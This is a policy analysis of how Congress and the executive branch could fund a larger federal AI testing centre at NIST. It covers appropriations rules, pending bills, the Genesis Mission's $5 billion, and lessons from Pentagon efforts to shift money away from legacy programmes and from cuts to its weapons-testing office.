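A federal programme is supposed to have both an authorisation and an appropriation, but it can run for years on an appropriation alone, as long as a broader law covers its work. The executive branch set up the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and Congress has funded it through NIST's research budget without passing a law to establish it. But if Congress authorised $100 million a year for the centre and appropriated nothing, the centre would have no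 money to spend.

The Purpose Statute lets an agency spend an appropriation only on the things Congress provided it for, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. Money for weather satellites can't pay for model tests. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money they don't yet have, so the centre's director can't sign a $50 million contract for chips in March and hope that Congress covers it in October. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act normally requires an agency to send money it receives from outside to the Treasury, so the centre can't keep a developer's payment for testing its model unless another law allows it.

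Congress puts money into accounts, each of which usually covers several programmes. Within one programme, an agency can generally cut its travel budget to buy computing time without telling Congress first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*. Moving money between programmes in the same account is called reprogramming. Agencies need no extra legal authority to do this, but they often have to notify committees in Congress, according to the budget glossary of Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005).

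Moving money from one account to another is a transfer, and it is illegal unless a law specifically allows it. Even then, under *31 USC 1532*, the money normally keeps its original purpose and restrictions. Without that rule, an agency could get around the Purpose Statute by passing money through a second account.

In recent years, section 505 of the yearly appropriations act has required the Commerce Department to notify both appropriations committees 15 days before it starts or ends a programme, reorganises an office, or adds more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, to an existing programme. For a centre with a $10 million budget, the $500,000 limit applies, so almost any useful increase requires notice. The committees have no formal veto, but they write the department's next budget, and agencies seldom go ahead over their objections.

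### Taking it from the rest of NIST

The simplest option would be for NIST to reprogram money from its other research. *Public Law 119–74* (2026) gave NIST's research account $1.249 billion for fiscal 2026, but reserved $405 million of this for local projects chosen by individual members of Congress and banned transferring that money to other purposes. The remaining $844 million or so pays for NIST's laboratories, whose work ranges from atomic clocks to fire safety. Taking $90 million for the centre would cut the laboratories' funding by about 11 percent.

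The act has no separate line for the centre within the account. The centre's $10 million comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the act. In that statement, Congress asked for at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Such statements aren't legally binding in themselves, but an agency that spent ten times that maximum would be defying the committees that fund it.

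NIST could try to take the money from its other AI work, which the committees would probably find easier to accept. That would provide only about $45 million if NIST spent no more than the required minimum on AI. It would also end the AI measurement research that the centre's testers rely on.

### Taking it from another part of Commerce

Section 103 of the same act lets the Commerce Department transfer money between its appropriations. It can move up to 5 percent out of any appropriation, but transfers cannot increase any appropriation by more than 10 percent. NIST's research account could therefore receive up to $125 million. The table shows how much the department could take from some other accounts under the 5 percent limit.

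| Commerce account | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Most that could leave | Amount Congress assigned to specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, ocean and fisheries operations | $4,540 million | $227 million | All |
| Satellites, ships and other equipment for the same agency | $1,577 million | $79 million | All |
| NIST buildings | $386 million | $19 million | $258 million |
| NIST support for manufacturers | $212 million | $11 million | All |

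A $90 million transfer is possible, judging by these percentages alone. It would take 2 percent of the operating budget of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, and increase NIST's research account by about 7 percent.

The rest of the act makes such a transfer much harder. Congress has assigned all of NOAA's operating budget either to amounts listed in tables or to local projects, whose money can't be transferred at all. Lutnick would have to tell the appropriations committees which weather or fisheries programme should shrink. Committee members who agree that AI testing is important might still refuse to close a forecasting office in their own state.

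Lawyers would also need to settle what the department could spend the transferred money on. Section 103 limits how far a transfer may increase an appropriation, which suggests that the money takes on the purpose of the account it enters. But under the general rule in the U.S. Code, transferred money keeps its original purpose, so a cautious official would want a firm answer before spending money appropriated for weather work on AI tests. Even after the money reached NIST, the $10 million ceiling in the explanatory statement would still apply to the centre, and the department would need the committees' tolerance again to exceed it.

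The department can't use section 103 to get money from the Energy Department or the Pentagon, since it covers only Commerce appropriations.

### Payments and loans from other agencies

Under the Economy Act, other agencies can pay the centre to do work they need. If the Energy Department wanted to know whether a model could safely help run a nuclear laboratory, it might pay the centre $3 million for the tests. This is probably the most practical way to increase the centre's funding modestly, because it doesn't require changing the centre's own appropriation.

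To raise $90 million, however, the centre would need 30 such orders a year. Each buyer would have to need the tests for its own work and pay for them from money Congress provided for that kind of work, so an agency can't place a $90 million order just to fund the centre. The centre's work would also depend on what its customers wanted to buy. A defence agency might pay for tests of cyberattacks but not for long-term research on whether models hide their intentions.

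The centre has already received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies improve their computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts the centre's 2026 resources at about $15 million. The loan lets the centre do more now, but repaying it may take money from later budgets.

Agencies could also borrow staff for AI testing. The borrowing agency generally has to reimburse the lending agency, unless the employee's work also serves the lending agency's purposes. Congress set a stricter rule for the commerce secretary's own office, which has to repay the employee's full salary and expenses for the whole assignment once it passes 180 days in a fiscal year.

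Congress has made such cooperation much easier for NOAA. The act lets NOAA's head use other agencies' staff, equipment and buildings without paying for them, and accept money that those agencies agree to provide. The act's paragraphs on NIST contain nothing similar. A clause like NOAA's would let the AI centre draw widely on other agencies' resources, though those agencies would still have to be willing to lend staff. If an experienced specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the centre would need to borrow 300 of them for a year to gain $90 million worth of work.

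### Fees and stopgap laws

Congress could instead let the centre charge developers. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of Commerce, keeps the fees it collects and expects to need nothing from general taxation. *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee's spending bill for fiscal 2027, would set the office's budget at $5.16 billion on these terms. If 10 developers each paid $9 million a year, the centre would have its $90 million without taking money from weather forecasting.

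An inventor who wants a patent has to pay the patent office, but developers submit their models to the centre voluntarily, so they could refuse the fee and skip the test. Fees would probably work only if Congress also made testing compulsory. The centre would also need some protection from the companies that paid it, as a private auditor would.

When Congress fails to pass a full-year appropriation by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for a few weeks or months. Under a continuing resolution, agencies normally can spend at about the previous year's rate but can't start new activities. At a rate of $10 million a year, the centre would get about $2.5 million from a three-month stopgap. Congress can write an exception, called an anomaly, for a programme that needs more. An anomaly for the centre would be faster than waiting for a full-year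 appropriation, but it would still take an act of Congress.

### The bill and the 2027 budget

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre its own legal basis. He introduced it on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, according to Congress's record of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The version before the committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032.

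The bill authorises twice what the centre gets now but appropriates nothing. The section on the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, and there would be no centre to spend the money for about the last nine months of the final authorised year.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" at the committee meeting and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for the amendment, according to FedScoop.

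Transformer reports a procedural reason for keeping the lower figure. According to two people familiar with the discussions, House rules bar authorising more than a ceiling set by its appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Both this explanation and Obernolte's could be true, since he may have doubted the exact amount and also known that $100 million would not get through.

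He had more freedom in the Great American AI Act, his draft with Lori Trahan that would make developers hire auditors. It would give the centre $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But many Democrats opposed the draft's limits on state AI laws. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues have a separate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would make the centre permanent and help the government hire technical experts more easily (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*).

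In April 2026, members of the House urged the appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). But the following month the committee approved H.R. 8845 by 32 votes to 28, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill would cut NIST's research account by a fifth, to $1 billion. Excluding local projects, NIST would have about $725 million, 14 percent less than in 2026. To give the centre more money, NIST's director would have to take it from laboratories that were already losing funding.

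The NIST part of the bill, like the 2026 act, sets no amount for the centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year on November 8, more than a month into fiscal 2027. Like the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. A new Congress could take it up again, but the centre's supporters would have to start over in committee.

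### What money would not fix

The centre also has difficulty hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte in July that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more at private companies. He wants the centre to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty" and agrees that this takes resources.

H.R. 9363 would allow higher pay for only 15 experts, and none could earn more than the vice president, who makes a little under $300,000 a year. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost less than $4.5 million. If the centre received $90 million more, it would have to spend most of that on ordinary government salaries, contractors and compute. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment too because he didn't yet know the right number.

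Experts may value some things more than pay. The centre still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Someone who accepts a lower salary to work there presumably expects to do useful work without political interference, and the events of 2026 made it harder for the centre to promise that.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press reports that members of Congress asked why in August.

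The administration then moved to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House, with three senior officials answering to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, The Information reported in October. A White House official told the publication that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change, according to a summary on CNA. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

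Critics worry that officials could suppress or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argued for leaving such decisions to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the White House connection could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Kratsios's office can't provide much money itself, because its whole budget is $8 million a year, less than the centre's, according to the House Science Committee's *Kratsios budget hearing charter* (2026).

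Some evidence suggests that the centre needed a closer connection. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers. If those advisers ignored the centre while it was inside Commerce, moving its leaders closer to them might help, but it could also make it easier for them to tell the centre what to find.

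When the administration dropped "safety" from the centre's name in 2025, officials said the change reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios has argued that NIST should concentrate on what it does best, which is writing standards that industries can adopt. That fits NIST's tradition, but by July he was also asking for people to test and evaluate models. The two roles imply quite different budgets, because a standards office can do a lot with 30 people and meeting rooms, while a testing laboratory needs chips, secure facilities and weapons specialists.

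H.R. 9363 would solve only part of this. A future administration couldn't abolish the centre without changing the law, at least until the section expires, and its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so what happened to Burns could happen again. Publication would be optional. Developers would submit their models voluntarily, and no government could use the information they provided to regulate them.

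Neither the bill nor any current law requires a developer or a federal official to act on what the centre finds. If a test showed that a new model could break into hospital networks and the developer disagreed, the centre could warn the developer and tell the White House, but it couldn't delay the release. A tenfold budget might produce much better evidence and leave the outcome unchanged. The extra money would still be worth something, since officials who wanted to act would know more. Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers, though it has a much larger budget and appears to have more influence inside its government.

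### How the Genesis Mission found $5 billion

While Congress debated $10 million more for testing, the administration found over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. It had announced the programme in November 2025 without a defined budget. The Energy Department leads it, and many other agencies take part. On July 22, 2026, the day he told Obernolte that the centre could use more resources, Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

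Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the agencies had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. An equal split of the $5 billion would give each project about $18 million, more than the largest award in the Energy Department's main call for proposals, which offered its bigger projects $6 million to $15 million over three years. Some of the money therefore probably goes to other things; the White House mentioned datasets, research facilities and further funding opportunities.

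The size of the agencies' research budgets probably made the shift possible. NSF's appropriation covers research across nearly all of science. If its managers choose a project that uses AI to design new materials over one that relies on ordinary chemistry, the money stays in the same account and still pays for materials research, so they don't need a transfer and sometimes don't need reprogramming either. The AI testing centre, by contrast, depends on one small, capped part of another agency's budget, and every way to get it more money involves crossing a budget limit set by Congress.

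The Genesis Mission also had the president's backing and gave each agency something it could use in its existing work. NASA, for example, can use AI to study climate data as part of the work Congress funds it to do. Paying to test whether chatbots help terrorists would be much harder for NASA to fit into its purpose.

### New money, redirected money and new labels

Press reports on the announcement don't divide the $5 billion by source, so any split is partly guesswork. Some of the money may be new. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, said in April that Congress had given it "fantastic support" but that more would be necessary. The clearest amount is the $293 million in that article's title, which the Energy Department offered in its call for proposals. That is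 about 6 percent of the $5 billion, but a call for proposals can use money that would otherwise have gone to different research.

Most of the $5 billion appears to be existing money, since Kratsios said agencies would provide it from their budgets. At the same hearing, he confirmed that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The president's request would cut NSF's budget by nearly 55 percent, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The House committee chose a 20 percent cut, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Either way, NSF would have to fund its AI projects from a smaller total.

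The requested cut to NSF, $4.8 billion, is almost as large as the Genesis commitment, but that doesn't mean one pays for the other. The cut is for a single year and Congress hasn't accepted it, while the commitment involves several agencies and awards that last for years. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Energy Department's offer but said it could not replace NSF's support for basic research, from which much of today's AI came.

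Some of the $5 billion could also be existing spending under a new label. NSF says it already invests more than $700 million a year in what it now calls *Super Intelligence*, the term that Trump ordered agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence". If NSF counted a five-year-old grant for machine learning in biology toward the Genesis Mission, the total would rise without any change in the research. To check for this, an auditor would need each agency's list of Genesis projects and the date it first agreed to fund each one.

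Agencies can also change priorities by spending slowly. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large differences between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he didn't know the details. Federal law limits how far the executive branch can withhold money that Congress has appropriated, a practice called impoundment. A slow review of grants isn't necessarily illegal, but researchers go without the grant money while it lasts.

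A proposed rule from the White House budget office would make research money easier to redirect. Political appointees, rather than the scientists who review proposals, would make the final decision on which research gets federal grants. Thousands of scientists objected, including several Nobel laureates. Kratsios defended the change by saying that too few grants aimed at groundbreaking ideas. An administration that wanted more research on AI safety could use this power to get it quickly, but the next administration could stop that research in the same way.

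Even without that rule, agencies could follow the example of the Genesis Mission to pay for AI testing and avoid most of the obstacles to enlarging the centre. NSF and the Energy Department could ask for proposals on how to evaluate AI systems and fund the best of them from their research budgets. A $90 million programme would be less than 2 percent of what agencies committed to the Genesis Mission. The money would go to universities and national laboratories, where researchers could develop better tests. But many of these researchers would have neither access to unreleased models nor an agreement with the developers to test them before they go on sale.

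## Older defence programmes and contractor resistance

A large increase in public money for AI testing would probably come partly from programmes that already have staff, contractors and supporters in Congress. Agencies have moved only small sums to AI testing so far, so predictions of how those supporters would react rest mostly on inference. The best comparisons come from the US defence budget, where officials have often tried to shift billions of dollars from old programmes to new ones. The resulting disputes were mostly about aircraft and vehicles, so they can show how resistance works but are not evidence that it would happen over AI safety.

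For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.1 trillion for defence through the yearly appropriations acts and another $350 billion outside them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The extra $90 million a year that Obernolte thinks CAISSI needs is less than 0.01 percent of the combined request.

### Why an established programme is hard to cut

Congress gives the Pentagon separate money for personnel, for operations and maintenance, for procurement (buying equipment), and for research, development and testing. In the 2027 request, procurement comes to $413.1 billion and research to $343.7 billion. If the Air Force retires a squadron, it saves mostly on fuel, spare parts and pay, which come out of operations and personnel money, while a team that builds tests for military AI would usually need research money. Even within one category, the rules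 for moving money, known as reprogramming, have a threshold of $15 million under the Senate Appropriations Committee's guidance for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon can instead propose the change in its next yearly request, but then it has to wait, and Congress can refuse.

Ending a contract early also costs money. The government can usually cancel a defence contract when it likes, but it has to pay for the work done so far and for winding down the rest. Suppose a company has received $400 million of a $1 billion contract. If closing the production line and settling with suppliers costs $150 million, the government saves $450 million instead of the $600 million left on the contract. It also has to pay the $150 million at the start, when the new programme needs money too. If the two sides disagree about who is at fault, the dispute can last for decades. The Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack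 aircraft in 1991, before the contractors had built one, and the lawsuit over the cancellation ended only in 2014.

A contractor can protect a programme by spreading the work across many states. If a missile's parts come from 35 states, 70 of the 100 senators have voters whose jobs depend on it. Those workers know what they would lose if it were cut, while most of the people a replacement programme would employ don't yet know they would benefit. Officials can be just as attached to a programme. A colonel who has spent fifteen years flying or buying one aircraft may sincerely believe in it, and probably knows more about it than anyone who wants to cut it.

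Rival companies can also slow the new programme. A company that loses a competition for a federal contract can file a protest with GAO, the congressional audit agency, which has up to 100 days to decide. The contracting agency normally has to delay the work until GAO rules. In 2008 Boeing successfully protested the Air Force's choice of a competitor's tanker aircraft, and the Air Force did not award Boeing the final contract until 2011. A small contract for AI tests would attract less opposition, but even 100 days is a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

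### The A-10

The A-10 is a slow, heavily armoured attack aircraft from the 1970s that supports ground troops. In its fiscal 2015 budget request, the Air Force proposed to retire the whole fleet and rely on newer aircraft that can do several jobs. Congress prohibited this, but the Air Force proposed it again in the next two budgets, according to GAO's *Force Structure* (2016).

The Air Force expected to save $4.2 billion over five years by retiring the A-10. GAO called the estimate incomplete and thought the true savings could be higher or lower, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The estimate omitted the possible cost of upgrading the A-10s if they stayed, which would have increased the savings, and the possible cost of keeping F-15s and F-16s in service longer to do the A-10's work, which would have reduced them. GAO's *What's in the Air Force A-10's Future?* (2017) concluded that the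 Air Force had made its decision without fully examining the consequences. Members of Congress who wanted to protect local jobs therefore had a respectable military reason to oppose the retirement. By August 2016 the Air Force had postponed full retirement to 2022, according to FlightGlobal.

Contractors played a small part in this because the manufacturer, Fairchild Republic, had delivered its last A-10 in 1984 and had no production line to defend. The aircraft's supporters were mainly pilots, ground troops and members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states.

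At least one senior officer tried to keep those pilots quiet. In 2015 the Air Force relieved Major General James Post of his command for discouraging officers from talking to Congress. Joel Bier, a retired A-10 instructor with more than 2,500 hours in the aircraft, describes the episode in a Dnes.bg opinion piece, *Какво американските ВВС не казват на Конгреса за A-10 Warthog*. He writes that a two-star general told hundreds of officers that praising the A-10 to Congress amounted to treason.

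Bier is a partisan source, but he explains in detail how the Air Force shrank the A-10 fleet while Congress forbade this. It moved aircraft to backup status, which reduced their funding, and turned down cheap upgrades on the grounds that the A-10 would soon retire. He says the fleet fell from nearly 350 aircraft in 2013 to 103.

The Air Force began fiscal 2026 with 162 A-10s and tried to retire them all, but Congress set a minimum of 103, according to Military Times' *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying* (2026). The Air Force kept the aircraft but stopped much of the work that supports them. The depot line that overhauled A-10s closed in February 2026, and the last class of new pilots graduated in April. The minimum covered aircraft but not mechanics or instructors. A minimum headcount for a developer's safety team could fail in the same way if executives cut the team's compute.

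Then the A-10 flew in the war with Iran and helped to recover a downed crew. The Air Force announced it would keep about 54 A-10s flying into 2029 and 2030. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved several measures to keep the fleet ready until then, but none that would stop its retirement, according to Military Times' *House panel backs A-10 Warthog through 2030, eyes autonomous successors* (2026). A separate House bill from July would raise the minimum fleet to 126 and bar further retirements until a replacement is fully operational. Its sponsors include members from Georgia and Missouri, which have the last two A-10 bases.

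Twelve years after the first proposal to retire the A-10, the Air Force had a date but still had not identified which aircraft would take over the plane's work. Congress's resistance was partly self-interested, because it protected bases, but Congress was also right that the Air Force lacked a clear replacement. The Air Force also wanted to retire older F-22 fighters in fiscal 2023 to pay for new aircraft, but GAO reports that Congress has prohibited this until fiscal 2028.

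### The Army's night court

The Army moved more money by going through its programmes one at a time. In 2018 Army Secretary Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, the chief of staff, began reviews they called "night court". They judged about 500 programmes, according to BloombergQuint's *Army's Five-Year Plan Outlines a $25 Billion Shift in Weaponry*. The U.S. Army reported that Esper told senators the deliberations took 50 hours. If that covered all 500, the average programme got six minutes, so their staff must have done most of the analysis beforehand.

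In its fiscal 2020 budget, the Army cancelled around 80 programmes and delayed or reduced another 106, according to Defense Daily. Its five-year plan moved $32.8 billion from them to six priorities, including long-range artillery, new combat vehicles and new helicopters (Breaking Defense's *Army Lumbers Into Future* (2019)). The original target was $25 billion. The shift averaged about $6.6 billion a year, less than 4 percent of the Army's $182 billion budget, and most of it was due in the later years. The Army requested the same total budget as the year before, so the priorities could grow only if other programmes shrank.

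Because Esper and Milley made the decisions themselves, a programme manager whose programme was cut had nobody higher in the Army to appeal to. Esper and Milley could also tell Congress exactly what the cuts would pay for, since the Army had chosen six priorities and 30 "signature programs" to receive the money, according to the U.S. Army's *Under Secretary remarks at Brookings Institute*. If a senator wanted to restore an old programme, they could ask which new one should lose money. Janes' *US Army set to cut or curtail 186 programmes* reports that the Army had started meeting key members of Congress by mid-January 2019, well before the budget came out.

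The Air Force also had senior support for retiring the A-10 and wanted newer aircraft. But it was trying to eliminate a famous fleet in one step, and GAO had found serious gaps in its reasoning. Many of the programmes the Army targeted were little known outside the Army.

In the second review, for fiscal 2021, the Army eliminated 41 programmes, freeing $324.1 million, and reduced 39 others, freeing $868.9 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders save $1.2 billion to fund modernization push*. The average elimination saved only about $8 million and the average reduction about $22 million, so trimming a few large programmes can free more money than closing many small ones. *Army Kills Laser-Guided Rocket, Cuts Bradley Buy in 'Night Court' Session* (2020) puts the fiscal 2021 savings at $2.4 billion, twice the official list's total, possibly because that figure includes other changes.

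Ryan McCarthy, Esper's successor, said the reviews would continue because budgets were flat (Brading, 2020, *Back in session*). Each round probably gets harder because the easiest cuts go first.

Congress did not accept every cut. The Army wanted to stop buying an upgraded Chinook transport helicopter for its regular units, but members of Congress from Pennsylvania, where Boeing builds the Chinook, fought for it. Congress repeatedly added money for the helicopter, and in 2024 the Army decided to produce it after all. That same year, the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter under one of its six priorities after spending about $2 billion on it. Even a well-run review that takes money from old programmes can't guarantee that the new ones will succeed.

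### The order to move 8 percent

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar shift across the Pentagon. He wanted to move roughly $50 billion, or 8 percent of the fiscal 2026 plan, from legacy programmes (older ones still funded after their purpose has lost priority) to President Trump's priorities, such as border security and missile defence. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $50B in planned funding to new priorities* (2025), 17 categories of spending were exempt.

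The Washington Post had reported that Hegseth wanted to cut 8 percent a year for five years. Air Force Times' *White House eyes 8% cut to defense budget to boost Trump priorities* explains that Robert Salesses, the acting deputy secretary, instead described a search for savings in the fiscal 2026 plan. The exemptions appear to have been large. The $50 billion target is 8 percent of $625 billion, but the Biden administration's plan for fiscal 2026 was around $877 billion, according to Defense One.

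Members of Congress asked the military services to list their low-priority programmes by March 1. The Pentagon replied that it was still working on a budget "relook" and would report the results soon, according to MeriTalk. The Army talked to Congress before releasing its cuts in 2019, but this time members had to ask what the department was planning. Hegseth had also set a percentage target before anyone had judged the individual programmes.

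By June the administration was asking Congress for a larger defence budget, according to Lopez in *Hegseth says shipbuilding, Golden Dome, nuclear deterrence make up DOD budget request*. Growth made the order easier to carry out because new priorities could be funded with smaller cuts to old programmes. It also makes the order's effect hard to measure, and it is unclear how much of the $50 billion came from legacy programmes. The Navy wanted to fund some destroyers and a second Virginia-class submarine through a separate spending law, but Congress put more money for these ships in the regular budget than the administration had requested (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

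### The cut to the Pentagon's testers

Hegseth had less trouble cutting the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after American rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he claimed this would save "more than $300 million per year" and said the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk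 fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order removed between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo left basic questions open, including who did the internal study behind it, why the office should have exactly 30 civilians, and where the $300 million came from. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging". CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, said it would be unable to meet its obligations to Congress.

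Hegseth later gave a broader reason for taking such risks, saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument has some force, because a delayed weapon protects nobody until it arrives. But it assumes that independent testing causes much of the delay, and Congress was still waiting for the Pentagon's analysis of the cuts a year later.

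*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more weapons, sometimes in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also lacked proper access to test data because the contractor that managed it had stopped work. The office went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or ended. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with hidden faults, but no confirmed case.

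Some of the staff came back, and by January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts, unevenly spread across its teams, according to GAO. The cyber team had grown from a low of five posts to nine, one short of its earlier size, while the land warfare team had five posts left out of 19. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place for AI expertise.

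### Money for testing military AI

The cut shows up only slowly in the budget. The amounts below come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which the Pentagon published under its secondary name, the Department of War.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | $349 million | $336 million | $112 million |
| All research, development and testing | $143 billion | $210 billion | $344 billion |
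| Operational testing as a share of the total | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Congress gave operational testing almost as much for 2026 as it had received in 2025, so the $300 million in savings that Hegseth promised did not appear in that year's budget. The 2027 request is $236 million below the 2025 amount, which is still a smaller cut than he promised. If Congress approves it, operational testing will get about 3 cents of every $100 in the research budget, down from 24 cents in 2025.

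In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to request "sufficient" money for the testing office to do its job. The administration then asked for $112 million, a third of the previous amount. The Pentagon could presumably claim that this was enough, since what counts as sufficient testing is open to argument. When Congress protected the A-10, it set a number, 103 aircraft, that anyone could check.

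The budget summary doesn't separate tests of AI from tests of ships or missiles, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon spends on testing military AI. The services also run tests with their own money. Searching the names of budget lines for "artificial intelligence" can be misleading too. The Army had three research lines with that name, totalling $68 million in fiscal 2026, and requested nothing for any of them in 2027. It may have ended the work or moved it to lines with other names. The three lines fund AI research in general, so even a complete record of them would not show how much went to testing.

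Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying more AI. In July 2025 it awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their general-purpose models, according to the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. That maximum is about seven times the 2027 request for operational testing of all weapons. A tester might need to find out, for example, whether an AI guidance system still works when an enemy jams it (War on the Rocks, 2025). That takes a realistic exercise with jamming equipment, because a developer's own laboratory tests may not reveal a failure.

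New systems can also bypass the office. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for getting new equipment to troops, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the about 110 programmes using it. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

### Why testers have few defenders

Suppose a new missile is due to enter full production in October. In a summer exercise, testers find that three out of ten missiles miss when jammed, and fixing the fault will take eight months. The delay makes the officer in charge of the programme miss a deadline that affects her next promotion. The contractor has to wait for its production money, and a member of Congress has to explain layoffs at the local factory. The soldiers who would have fired the faulty missiles gain the most from the delay, but they don't know it, and many haven't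 enlisted yet.

When the tests go well, the testers have spent money and time confirming what the programme's owner already believed. The accidents they prevent are hard to count at a budget hearing.

Congress created the testing office over furious objections, according to Responsible Statecraft, and the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes efforts over the next four decades to weaken the office and its tests. With fewer staff, the office has to rely more on analysis from the services and the companies whose weapons it is supposed to judge.

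The office's most obvious supplier, the Institute for Defense Analyses, is also a weak ally. The non-profit research organisation did much of the office's analysis and expected to shrink when it lost the work, but it doesn't have factories in dozens of states. An aircraft maker that lost $300 million a year could call on its suppliers, their workers and the senators who represent them for support.

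The testers' main defenders are a few members of Congress and former officials. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the cuts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In August 2026, members of both chambers' armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They also complained that the Pentagon had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its website. Without those reports, voters and journalists are less likely to know that the office exists, which may reduce its future support.

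Testers could meet less resistance if they started earlier, while a design is still cheap to change. GAO recommended this in December 2025, among 13 changes to the Pentagon's testing policies. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and partly with five, according to GAO, but the members of Congress wrote that it had carried out none by August. For AI, starting early would mean testing a model during training, when the developer could still change the data, instead of a week before release.

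### Contractors and AI safety

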